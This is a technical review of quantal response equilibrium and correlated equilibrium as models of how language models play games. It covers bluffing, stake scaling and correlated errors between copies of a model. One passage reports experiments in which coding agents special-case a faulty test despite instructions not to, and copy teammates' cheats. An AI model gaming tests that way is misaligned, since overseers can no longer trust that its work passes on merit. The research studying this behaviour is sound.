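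The same fault made Kimi K2 look like a strategic player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The default move was to defect, and it replaced 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves. Constant defection wins against mostly cooperative opponents. The first version reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 and credited it with "strategic defection timing". In a control auction, the default was to bid half of one's value, which is the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to bid perfectly.

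The first version also reported that bluffing had converged to within 4% of an equilibrium rate of 0.34. That equilibrium rate was based on payoffs that the game didn't use. With the real payoffs, a challenger facing a claim that is a bluff with probability p gains 4p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is zero at p = 1/3. Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed an exact equilibrium in which every claim of 3 or more is a bluff with this probability. In it, players holding 1 or 2 always bluff and players holding 3 never do, so the bluffing rate among the three lowest numbers is 2/3. In the models' real answers, the rate was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the round. The recorded rate was 0.34 only because it also counted default answers, which are never bluffs.

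### What the corrected λ values measure

After removing the two models with mostly empty answers, Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ in Strategic Claim for the other five. They then tested QRE by predicting whether a player would bluff in each round in which it held 1, 2 or 3. They fitted each prediction rule on 70% of the games and tested it on the other 30%. One rule was a logit response with a fitted λ. The simplest alternative was a fixed bluffing rate for each model, which ignores payoffs. The last two columns of the table give the geometric mean of the probabilities each rule assigned to what the model actually did, where a coin toss would score 50%.

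| Model | λ | Bluffing rate with 1, 2 or 3 | Fixed rate | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 11% | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 29% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 71% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 63% | 52% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 73% | 54% | 50% |

The fixed rate predicted at least as well as QRE for every model, and much better for GPT-4o-mini. The fitted λ was about zero for almost all the models on this narrower decision, although it was well above zero when fitted to the full set of claims. The figures for Gemini 2.5 are less reliable because some of its answers were cut off and had to be reconstructed from its reasoning.

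The λ values are hard to interpret because they depend on a payoff index that does not match the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun kept this index from their first version. It values an honest claim of v at v + 0.6g and a bluff of c at (1 − g)(c + 2) − 4g, where g is the assumed chance of a challenge. But the game never awarded players the number they claimed. Also, g is not an estimate of what the models expected, since it starts at 0.4 and moves up or down by a fixed rule that depends on the opponent's thresholds.

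These choices matter a good deal. For a player holding 1, the index initially values a bluff of 6 at 3.2 and honesty at 1.24. If the opponent sets a threshold of 5 or lower three times in a row, g rises to 0.557 and the index narrowly favours honesty. This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini has the highest λ although it hardly ever bluffs. A high λ means that its claims agree with the index, and the index often favours honest claims.

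In the prisoner's dilemma, the six models with usable answers cooperated in between 85% and 99.5% of rounds, yet the estimated λ was zero for all of them, which would normally mean that they chose at random. The payoff index did not favour cooperation on average, and the logit formula can't describe players who reliably choose the action with the lower payoff. Cooperation may still have been sensible, because the models didn't know when the game would end.

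When Pechon-Elkins and Chun simulated players who followed the logit formula exactly, their method recovered λ accurately from the number of games they had, so small samples are not the main reason QRE failed the held-out test. The failure reflects the formula, the payoff index and the assumed expectations taken together. A version that uses the game's real payoffs might do better.

Logit quantal response would still have trouble explaining Claude Haiku 4.5, whose bluffing rate rose from 50% when it held a 1 to 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3. Against a given opponent, a bluff of 5 earns the same whatever number the player holds. An honest 3 never earns less than an honest 1, because it beats at least as many claims and draws at least as many mistaken challenges. The gain from bluffing therefore cannot grow as the number rises, and the player also has fewer bluffs to choose from. For any λ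 above zero, a logit player would bluff less often with a 3 than with a 1, whatever it expected of its opponent, as long as those expectations didn't depend on its own number.

A small experiment on temperature was inconclusive. Claude Haiku's bluffing rate was 57% at temperature 0.3, 65% at 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 55% at 1.0. The rates show no trend, but with ten games at each setting, differences of this size could easily be chance.

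### The same payoffs in different words

If errors depend only on payoffs, rewording the rules should make no difference. Pechon-Elkins and Chun wrote three descriptions of Strategic Claim: the original with its story of claims and challenges, a formal one in academic language, and a bare statement of the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed at almost the same rate under all three, 59%, 59% and 58%. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original wording, 67% with the formal one and 65% with the bare one. (The first version had reported zero bluffing in all the reworded games, because the analysis read from a field that was empty.)

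For GPT-4o-mini, the new wording raised the log-odds of bluffing by about 3, which has the same effect as adding 3/λ to the payoff from a bluff. At λ = 1 that is 3 points, the entire prize for making the higher claim. Besides changing the style, the new versions dropped the word "bluff" and showed each round's range of permitted claims starting from the player's own number. Either change could account for some of the effect. Whatever the cause, a λ estimated from one description of a game may not apply to another description of the same game.

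A game's name can matter as much as its wording. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that answers well-known textbook games perfectly. They asked it to write an equilibrium strategy for each player in unnamed games with random payoffs, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It succeeded on 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

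The standard of success was lenient. Each answer's score was the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses, divided by twice the range of payoffs. An answer passed if its score was below 0.10, and only the best of the model's four attempts counted. In ordinary matching pennies, with Column playing 50–50, Row could play heads anywhere between 30% and 70% of the time and still pass. Even so, the model passed in 34% of the two-action games, while the simple rule of picking the single action whose worst outcome is least bad passed in 72%. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success rate on those games to 10%.

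Training on games with two and three actions helped the model solve larger ones. When it learned from correct solutions, its success on five-action games rose from 2% to 61%, or to 33% if only its first attempt counted. Nie and colleagues also trained it without showing it solutions, using a reward that was higher the less players could gain by switching strategies. This reward directly penalises errors that lose players a lot of payoff, but the results were less reliable. Success on five-action games was 58%, 40% and 14% in three training runs, an average of 37%.

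The trained models' remaining errors seem to depend on how hard the solution is to find. Nie and colleagues hid three-action games inside tables with twelve actions per player by adding actions that were plainly worse than others. The model trained on solutions passed 95% of these, but trained models nearly always failed on games where all twelve actions mattered. A logit player's error rate depends on the expected payoffs, not on how hard they are to work out, so a single λ can't describe these models in both easy and hard games.

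Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for human subjects face a related difficulty. People depart from textbook solutions partly because working them out takes effort, whereas a model may reproduce a solution from its training text. Four tests might distinguish people's departures from models' departures: whether they depend on the conditions of the choice, fall more on one side of the standard prediction, depend on earlier rounds when the game repeats, and survive a paraphrase. The paraphrase test can give different results for different models, since GPT-4o-mini's bluffing changed sharply between descriptions and Claude Haiku's did not.

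In Foster's experiments, six models had to choose between two letters with equal probability and could see their previous choices. Five of them switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with half for a fair coin. In all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences of ten choices, each letter came up exactly five times, which a fair coin would do in only about 12. Anyone who estimates λ from a long conversation as if each choice were independent will therefore misjudge how random the model is.

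### Raising the stakes alone

Foster also ran the most direct test of whether stakes matter, using a version of matching pennies in which Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. Row earns k times a base prize for top against left, twice the base prize for bottom against right, and the base prize otherwise. Column earns the base prize in those first two outcomes and twice the base prize in the others. In Nash equilibrium, Row plays top half the time and Column plays left with probability 1/k. Foster used base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000 and kept everything else the same.

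For a logit player, multiplying all the prizes by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. With k = 8 and a λ of 0.1 per dollar, logit QRE predicts that Row plays top 84% of the time at $10, 60% at $100 and 51% at $1,000. The language models did not behave like this. A tenfold increase in the base prize changed no model's average choice rate by more than 4.4 percentage points.

An average can hide changes that cancel out, but individual results don't fit a fixed λ either. With reasoning and k = 8, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 played top 93% of the time at $100. If it expected the same behaviour from Column at every prize, a fixed λ would imply 56% at $10 and almost 100% at $1,000, for an average of 83% over the three prizes. Its actual average was 95%. When Gemma 4 answered immediately as Column, it chose left 21% of the time at $10, 40% at $100 and 25% at $1,000. If a logit player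 chose left 21% of the time at $10, and its λ and expectations stayed the same, it would almost never choose left at the larger prizes.

Raising one prize relative to the others had a large effect on the models' choices, while raising all the prizes together had almost none. With k = 2, the six models that Foster tested with reasoning all played top about half the time as Row. With k = 8, they played it between 95% and 99.7% of the time, close to the 96% of people who did so in Goeree and Holt's original experiment. Luce's power rule predicts both results because it depends on the ratios between payoffs. A logit rule can reproduce them only if λ falls in proportion as the prizes rise.

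The dollars were imaginary, which limits the conclusion. Foster points out that people choosing between lotteries became more cautious when experimenters scaled up real prizes, but not when they scaled up hypothetical ones. A model receives no money even if the prompt says the prize is real. The nearest equivalent of a larger real prize might be a larger reward in training, and changing the numbers in a prompt doesn't test that.

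The models also did not choose at random in the way that λ assumes. With k = 4 or 8, Foster tested Gemma 4 on 72 versions of the prompt for Row, which differed in the prizes, the letters that stood for the actions and the order of the actions. In 65 of them, it gave the same answer in all 40 runs. With k = 2, where the two actions are equally good if Column chooses evenly, it picked the first action listed in all 1,440 runs. Averaged over both orders, it played top exactly 50% of the time, which looks like perfect randomising. In QRE's terms, a preference for the first action is a payoff shock that stays the same from one run to the next, so an analyst gets a huge λ from a single prompt but a moderate one from pooling different prompts.

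A random number generator also changed the results. Foster let the models request random numbers before choosing, without telling them what probabilities to use. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in nearly every game, and with k = 8 its rate of playing top fell from 95% to 55%, close to Nash equilibrium. Gemma 4 requested numbers in 98% of its decisions with k = 2 but in only 7% with k = 4 or 8, and kept playing top almost every time. The generator didn't change the payoffs, so a λ estimated for Claude Haiku without it would badly mispredict the model's choices with it.

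## Errors shared between players

QRE multiplies the two players' probabilities to get the probability of a pair of actions. If Row plays heads 60% of the time and Column plays heads 30% of the time, QRE predicts that both will play heads in 18% of rounds. This is correct only if the players' errors are independent. That assumption is reasonable for two strangers in separate laboratory cubicles, but two AI agents may be copies of one model given nearly the same prompt, so their errors could be correlated.

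### Two copies of one model

Suppose two copies of a model each choose between A and B without communicating. In half of all games, some feature of the prompt that the analyst hasn't recorded, such as the order of the options, makes each copy choose A with probability 0.9. In the other half, it makes each choose B with probability 0.9. Over many games, each copy chooses A half the time. But the copies match when both choose the option the feature favors (probability 0.81) or both choose the other (0.01), so they match in 82% of games, compared with 50% if their choices were independent.

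In ordinary matching pennies, logit QRE has both players choosing heads half the time for every λ. This fits each player's frequencies perfectly, but Row, who wins when the coins match, wins 82% of the rounds instead of the predicted 50%. Changing the distribution of payoff shocks doesn't fix this, because structural QRE requires the shocks to be independent between players.

Shared errors can also change what a third player should do. In the three-player game of shared effort, high effort pays 1.2 if all three choose it and 0.2 otherwise, while low effort pays 0.6. Suppose the other two players are the copies and A is high effort. If their errors were independent, both would choose high effort 25% of the time, and it would be worth 0.45 to the third player. Because their errors are shared, both choose it 41% of the time, so it is worth 0.61, slightly more than low effort. A third player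 who knew exactly how often each copy chooses high effort, but not that their errors are shared, would wrongly choose low effort.

### When knowing the prompt restores independence

Each copy normally draws its tokens with its own random numbers, so the two draws are independent once the prompt is fixed. In the games where the feature favours A, both copies choose A 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). An analyst who records the feature and studies the two kinds of game separately will find no correlation in either.

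Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the correlation between copies' errors in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities, all given before any communication between copies. After they subtracted the average error for each question and run, the errors of two copies were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. Some models used different versions of the prompt in different runs. When the researchers ignored the run and subtracted only the average for the question, the correlation rose to as much as 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 in the example of the two copies.

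The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, because a model that overestimates a quantity once tends to overestimate it every time. Averaging the answers of thirty copies therefore reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with using a single copy.

Players' choices can be independent without forming a QRE. In matching pennies, when the prompt favours heads, Column plays heads 90% of the time against a Row who does the same, and so mostly chooses the worse action. In a game where both players earn 1 for matching, the same behaviour is a logit QRE at λ = 2.75. Both players choosing tails 90% of the time is another QRE at the same λ, so the prompt selects one of two equilibria. Data pooled across prompts are a mixture of the two, which no single QRE can reproduce.

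An analyst with full records can condition on the prompt, but a player often can't. An opponent who sees neither copy's prompt can use only long-run frequencies. A copy sees its own prompt, but it may not know whether the other copy received the same one, or which feature of the text is influencing its choice. If it knows that the two prompts share that feature, it can infer from its own choice of A that the other copy chose A with probability 0.82.

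The order in which options are listed could plausibly cause errors shared between players. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to attend the same event but one prefers opera and the other football. When the models answered directly, eleven of twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on opera, regardless of which model was the first player. Opera was both the first player's favourite and the first option listed, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. If the models were following the list order, and that order had varied between games without the analyst's knowledge, they would have seemed to be coordinating through a hidden signal.

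### Correlated equilibrium

Game theorists have had a concept for linked choices since 1974, when Robert Aumann proposed what became known as correlated equilibrium. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying, given that the other obeys. Write p(j, k) for the probability that the mediator recommends j to Row and k to Column, and u(j, k) for Row's payoff. For every recommended action j and every alternative q, the following must hold:

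sum over k of p(j, k) × [u(q, k) − u(j, k)] ≤ 0.

Column's constraints have the same form.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates the idea with the game of chicken. Each player can yield or hold firm. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both hold firm, both get nothing. The mediator chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which somebody yields. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or hold firm, so the player gets 4 on average by yielding and 3.5 by holding firm. A player told to hold firm knows that the other will yield, so the player gets 7 by holding firm and 6 by yielding. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the game's only symmetric Nash equilibrium.

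Any event that the players observe, such as a coin toss that sends both to the opera or both to the football, can replace the mediator. Aumann also points out that the probabilities, like those of a mixed strategy, can describe the other players' uncertainty about a definite choice. This fits Gemma 4 in Foster's experiments rather well, since it nearly always gave the same answer to a given version of the prompt.

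Aumann proved that correlated equilibrium follows if it is common knowledge that every player maximises expected payoff given their information, and if the players share a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information does. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reports that most people given a mediator's recommendations in experiments have followed them, although it is hard to tell why.

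Correlated equilibrium allows shared signals but no mistakes. The two copies in matching pennies don't satisfy it, because after choosing heads, Column wins 18% of the time and could win 82% by switching.

### Adding errors to correlated equilibrium

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, combine the two ideas. They call the inequalities above obedience constraints, and replace the zero on the right-hand side with a nonnegative slack that can differ by player and recommended action. The slack limits how much a player may lose by obeying, weighted by how often the recommendation comes up. In the example of the two copies, Column chooses heads half the time and would gain 0.64 each time by switching, so this behaviour needs a slack of 0.32.

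Correlated QRE is the joint distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the relaxed constraints, which makes it the closest to giving every combination of actions equal probability. It always exists, because any Nash equilibrium satisfies the constraints, and it is unique, because entropy is strictly concave. As the slack increases from zero, it changes from the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy to, eventually, the distribution where every combination of actions is equally likely.

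The entropy rule limits the model's use for copies of an AI system. In ordinary matching pennies, making all four pairs of actions equally likely satisfies every constraint even without slack, and no distribution has higher entropy. Correlated QRE therefore predicts 25% for each pair whatever the slacks are, and it misses the 82% rate of matching just as ordinary QRE does. The same is true of the game in which both players earn 1 for matching. The model produces correlation only when the payoffs rule out uniform play, whereas an unrecorded feature of a prompt can produce it in any game.

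The model can also predict correlation between players who share nothing. One example is matching pennies with a prize of 9, where Row has no slack and Column has a slack of 0.3 for each action. In the highest-entropy solution, Row plays heads 59% of the time and Column 34%. Players who chose independently at those rates would match 47% of the time, but the model predicts 66% because it lets Row play tails only if Column rarely plays heads at the same time. That condition makes sense if a mediator is advising Row, but without a mediator or other shared signal, it is unclear what would produce the correlation.

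### How well correlated QRE fits people and AI agents

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on the twelve two-by-two games that Selten and Chmura had run with students. They added 201,600 one-shot decisions by six OpenAI models. The main text describes these as GPT-5.x models, but the appendix lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, each with its "mini" version. They measured misfit as the KL divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies of action pairs, so zero is a perfect fit.

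| Players | Sets of data | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI pairs | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human–AI pairs | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

A misfit of 0.0040 means that the model assigned the observed play, on (geometric) average, 99.6% of the probability that a perfect model would have assigned it. For AI pairs, the figure is 79% with correlated QRE and 78% with logit QRE, so allowing correlation does little to improve the poor fit.

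Each model was scored on the same data used to fit its parameters. Logit QRE had one parameter per game, λ, while correlated QRE had four slacks. The frequencies of the four action pairs must add up to 1, so only three of them can vary freely. For the human data, Zhao and colleagues also tried a version of correlated QRE with a single slack, which makes the comparison fairer. Its average misfit was 0.0072, still lower than logit's, but it beat logit in only six of the twelve games.

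For the AI pairs, chance could account for much of the advantage of correlated QRE. When a model is already right, each extra parameter lowers its misfit by roughly 1/(2n) by fitting random variation in n observations. There are only three free numbers to fit, so the four slacks count as at most three parameters, two more than λ alone. Each set of AI data contained 200 pairs of actions, so two extra parameters should lower the misfit by about 0.005, compared with the actual advantage of 0.0073. This estimate is rough, because neither model contains the other and neither fits the AI data well. The human data contain thousands of pairs per game, so chance can't explain the advantage there.

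It is unclear whether the AI decisions could have been correlated. Each came from a separate request that included no history, public signal or information about the opponent. Zhao and colleagues collected some pairs of decisions for the same match and assembled others afterwards from decisions collected separately. They also shuffled the action labels, which could have created a shared error if both players in a match saw the same order. A better fit for correlated QRE doesn't establish that the models' errors were linked. The direct test is to compare how often each pair of actions occurred with the product of the two players' individual action frequencies.

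The human–AI result is easier to explain, because no person in these data played against an AI model. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the students' choice frequencies by the models', so the data contain no correlation by construction. Logit QRE also multiplies the players' probabilities, and it fitted better despite having fewer parameters. These data don't show how people and AI models would behave when they play each other.

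In the human data, the correlation may be real without any signal. If habits differed between Selten and Chmura's small groups of students, or drifted over the 200 rounds, pooling the data would create correlation between Row's and Column's choices, just as pooling data from two versions of a prompt does.

Zhao and colleagues also report a lower average misfit for correlated QRE in six of seven larger two-player games between AI models. But the figures for logit QRE in two of the seven games can't be right. Its average misfit is 10.6 in a game with nine pairs of actions and 7.4 in one with 25. At λ = 0, logit QRE makes every pair equally likely, so its misfit can't exceed ln 9 (about 2.2) and ln 25 (about 3.2) respectively. The search for the best λ was supposed to include zero, so the fitting must have failed. These two games account for nearly all of the reported average advantage. In the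 other five, the average advantage is about 0.06, on misfits of around 1. In a three-player game, correlated QRE did better for all 56 combinations of models, with an average misfit of 0.50 against 0.63, but it had nine slacks, while logit QRE had only λ.

### Wrong answers that different models share

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors, but many remain. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models.

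Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random. But this can't easily explain why agreement rises with accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared 130 models using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models still made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason.

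More recent work finds shared errors in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

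The effect on joint mistakes depends on error rates as well as correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and no correlation, both err on 1% of claims. In one set of tests, which read the models' judgements from their internal activations, the correlation averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. At error rates of 10%, these correlations would raise the joint error to 4.2% and 3.3%. Choosing a model from another family helps a little, but a more accurate model could help more.

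In a game with more than two AI players, the correlations between pairs of players' errors don't determine how often all the players err together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That rate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

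These studies measure correlation across questions, and a game is more like a single question. If two models both favour the same bad action in one game with a fixed prompt, their sampled actions can still be independent. The analyst can then correct each model's payoffs separately, as they would for a bias in the reference policy. Correlation appears when the analyst pools different games or prompts, or when a player doesn't know which game or prompt the others are facing.

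### Common causes and influence

Agents can also make the same mistake because one has seen the other make it. An experimenter can distinguish this influence from a common cause by setting one agent's action and watching the other. Suppose two copies of a model each choose A half the time, and their choices are linked only because both respond to the same feature of the prompt. If the experimenter forces one copy to choose B, the other still chooses A half the time. If the second copy had been imitating the first, its choices would change.

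Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this method in 17 experiments on AI agents that write code. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail, and instructions not to write special code to pass it. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke this rule 7% of the time when working alone. Agents in teams could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

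In the first round the record was empty, so no agent could have copied another, yet 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence. The sentence was a common cause, but it creates correlation only if some agents receive it and others don't. Suppose an analyst pools pairs of agents, half with the sentence and half without. Agents would cheat 25% of the time overall, so independence predicts that both members of a pair would cheat 6% of the time, but the actual rate would be 10%. If every pair had the sentence, cheating would be more common but uncorrelated.

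Vaid measured influence by planting cheats in the record while holding the task fixed. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and when the record included an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid then placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The gap may partly have a common cause, since agents whose problem invites cheating are more likely both to cheat and to have a neighbour who does. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of influence because they changed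 only the record.

When one agent influences another, the model needs a different game as well as a different error term. An agent that reads a teammate's submission moves after that teammate, so the game should have successive moves and include the record in what the later agent knows. An "accepted" label in the record may raise the expected payoff of cheating by making it seem more likely to succeed. The code itself may show the agent how to cheat, which in effect adds an action to those it can choose from. Vaid's results suggest that both matter. When the record also showed that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so the label had an effect, but most agents still copied the cheat.

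## Which beliefs lead players to quantal response equilibrium

Everyone in a game can be rational, and everyone can be certain of it, without anyone knowing what the others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* sets out what does follow from rationality and common belief in rationality. Players avoid strictly dominated actions, then any actions that become dominated once the first ones are gone, and so on. An action is strictly dominated if another action, or a mixture of actions, pays more whatever the other players do. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, use a game in which this settles everything:

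| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row plays down** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

Down gives Row a higher payoff than up in both columns, and right gives Column a higher payoff than left in both rows. In matching pennies, no action is dominated, so common belief in rationality does not rule out any action.

### What Nash equilibrium needs besides rationality

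In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) treat a mixed strategy as a conjecture, meaning the probabilities one player assigns to another's actions. They count a player as knowing something if the player assigns it probability 1. For two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures.

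The proof is short. If Column thinks Row might play heads, then heads must be a best response to Row's conjecture, because Column knows Row's conjecture and payoffs and knows that Row is rational. The same is true of every action that either player thinks the other might take, so the conjectures, treated as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium. Neither player has to know that the other knows any of this, so common knowledge plays no part, although many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had written that it did.

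Knowing what someone else expects is a strong requirement, but it can be met. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain.

With three or more players, the result also requires a common prior, as in Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium, and common knowledge of the players' conjectures. The players must still know the payoffs and each other's rationality. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between a safe 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and nothing if they don't. All three think that Rowena and Colin each play heads half the time. Matt also thinks that the coins match three times out of four, so Matt takes the bet, which is worth 2.25 under that belief. Everyone is rational and knows everyone's conjectures, but this isn't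 a Nash equilibrium, because the bet would be worth only 1.5 if the coins were independent. The missing condition is common knowledge of the conjectures, since Matt isn't certain that Rowena and Colin know what Matt expects. A third player who faces two copies of one language model could easily be in Matt's position, expecting their choices to be correlated.

*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) collects the related results. Common knowledge of rationality alone gives the rationalizable actions, those a player could justify by some chain of beliefs about rational opponents. Adding a common prior over everyone's choices gives correlated equilibrium. If that prior also treats the players' choices as independent, the result is Nash equilibrium.

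### Three premises about players with shocks

In structural QRE the players also have payoff shocks that the others can't see. Liu and Maccheroni asked what such players will do under three premises:

- Each player maximises payoff plus shock, given what that player expects of the others.
- The players commonly believe this.
- Every player's beliefs fit the true distribution of the shocks, and the players commonly believe that they do.

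QRE assumes that players have correct expectations about actions. None of the premises states this assumption, so they support QRE only to the extent that it follows from them.

To find out, Liu and Maccheroni start with every pair of a shock and an action, then eliminate pairs in steps. At each step, they remove a pair if the action isn't a best response, given that shock, to any belief still allowed. A belief is allowed if it matches the shock distribution and assigns zero probability to pairs removed in earlier steps. Suppose heads is the only action left for some range of shocks. Players must then choose heads at least as often as those shocks occur, so all later beliefs must assign heads at least that probability.

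Their first example is ordinary matching pennies, with each shock drawn independently and uniformly between −2 and 2. If Row expects Column to play heads with probability q, Row plays heads when

ε(H) − ε(T) ≥ 1 − 2q.

At the start, q could be anything from 0 to 1. Row plays heads even if q is 0 when the shock to heads exceeds the shock to tails by at least 1. The difference between the two shocks exceeds x with probability (4 − x)²/32, for x between 0 and 4, so Row plays heads with probability at least 9/32, or about 0.28. The same bound holds for tails and for both of Column's actions.

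At the second step, Row knows that q is at least 9/32, so Row plays heads whenever the shock difference is at least 1 − 2 × 9/32 = 7/16, which has probability 0.40. In general, a lower bound of q at one step becomes (3 + 2q)²/32 at the next. The bounds are 0, 0.28, 0.40, 0.45, 0.48 and so on, converging to 1/2. Since heads and tails must each have a probability of at least 1/2, only the QRE is left.

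Each step uses one more layer of belief. The bound of 0.28 requires only that players are rational, and the bound of 0.40 requires each to believe that the other is. The bounds also depend on the size of the shocks. If the shocks ranged only from −0.75 to 0.75, the bound would rise only to 1/8. If they ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, it would stay at 0, because heads is worth playing against someone who always plays tails only when the shock difference exceeds 1, and no difference could be that large.

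### What survives the elimination

Liu and Maccheroni's first theorem is that every QRE survives in any finite game. If everyone expects the QRE, each player's action under each shock is a best response to an allowed belief, so no step can remove that action.

The converse needs a further condition, and their second theorem gives one for games with two players and two actions each. The lower bound on an action's probability converges to the lowest probability that the action has in any QRE if at least one of these holds:

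- One player's payoff difference between the two actions is the same whatever the other player does.
- The action and one of the other player's actions favour each other, so that each compares best with its alternative when the other player is choosing its partner.

If a game has several QREs and some action meets neither condition, the bound on each action's probability stays strictly below that action's lowest probability across the QREs. Some play outside the range of the QREs therefore also survives.

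Liu and Maccheroni illustrate the second condition with a game about vaccination between health workers and everyone else. Each group would rather the other got vaccinated, so vaccination in one group makes refusal more attractive to the other, and refusal in one makes vaccination more attractive to the other. With logit shocks and λ = 0.5, the bounds converge to the game's only QRE, in which about 60% of health workers and 3% of the others are vaccinated.

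The shared-effort game with two players also meets the second condition, because high effort by one player makes high effort more attractive to the other. But at λ = 10 it has several QREs. Players choose high effort 2% of the time in the lowest and 99.7% of the time in the highest. The bounds converge to those two figures, so the three premises allow any pair of choice probabilities between them, including pairs that aren't a QRE. The premises give a single prediction only if the QRE is also unique.

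In matching pennies, no two actions favour each other. Column's heads favours Row's heads, which favours Column's tails, which favours Row's tails, which favours Column's heads. The game therefore meets neither condition, and because it has only one QRE, the theorem's negative half doesn't apply either. The bounds converged with uniform shocks between −2 and 2, but they may not in other cases.

Liu and Maccheroni show that the second condition fails in all but degenerate cases if either player has more than two actions or if there are more than two players. They conclude that QRE may be too demanding as a general prediction and suggest the bounds as a more robust starting point.

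### Matching pennies with a prize of 9

With two actions and logit shocks, the bounds are easy to compute. Row's lowest possible probability of heads is the logit response to Column's lowest, and Row's highest is the response to Column's highest. Column wants to mismatch, so Column's lowest is the response to Row's highest, and Column's highest is the response to Row's lowest.

At λ = 1, rationality alone puts Row's probability of heads above 0.27 and Column's between 0.27 and 0.73. A second step raises Row's lower bound to 0.84, because heads is very attractive to Row if Column plays it even 27% of the time. After four steps, Row's probability is between 0.85 and 0.91, and Column's is between 0.27 and 0.33. After eight, Row's is between 0.886 and 0.897. The bounds converge to the QRE probabilities, 0.894 for Row and 0.313 for Column.

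At λ = 5 the elimination rules out almost nothing. Liu and Maccheroni give this case as their second example and report that all the lower bounds stay extremely close to zero. The table shows the ranges that survive at four values of λ.

| λ | Row plays heads, surviving range | Row, QRE | Column plays heads, surviving range | Column, QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
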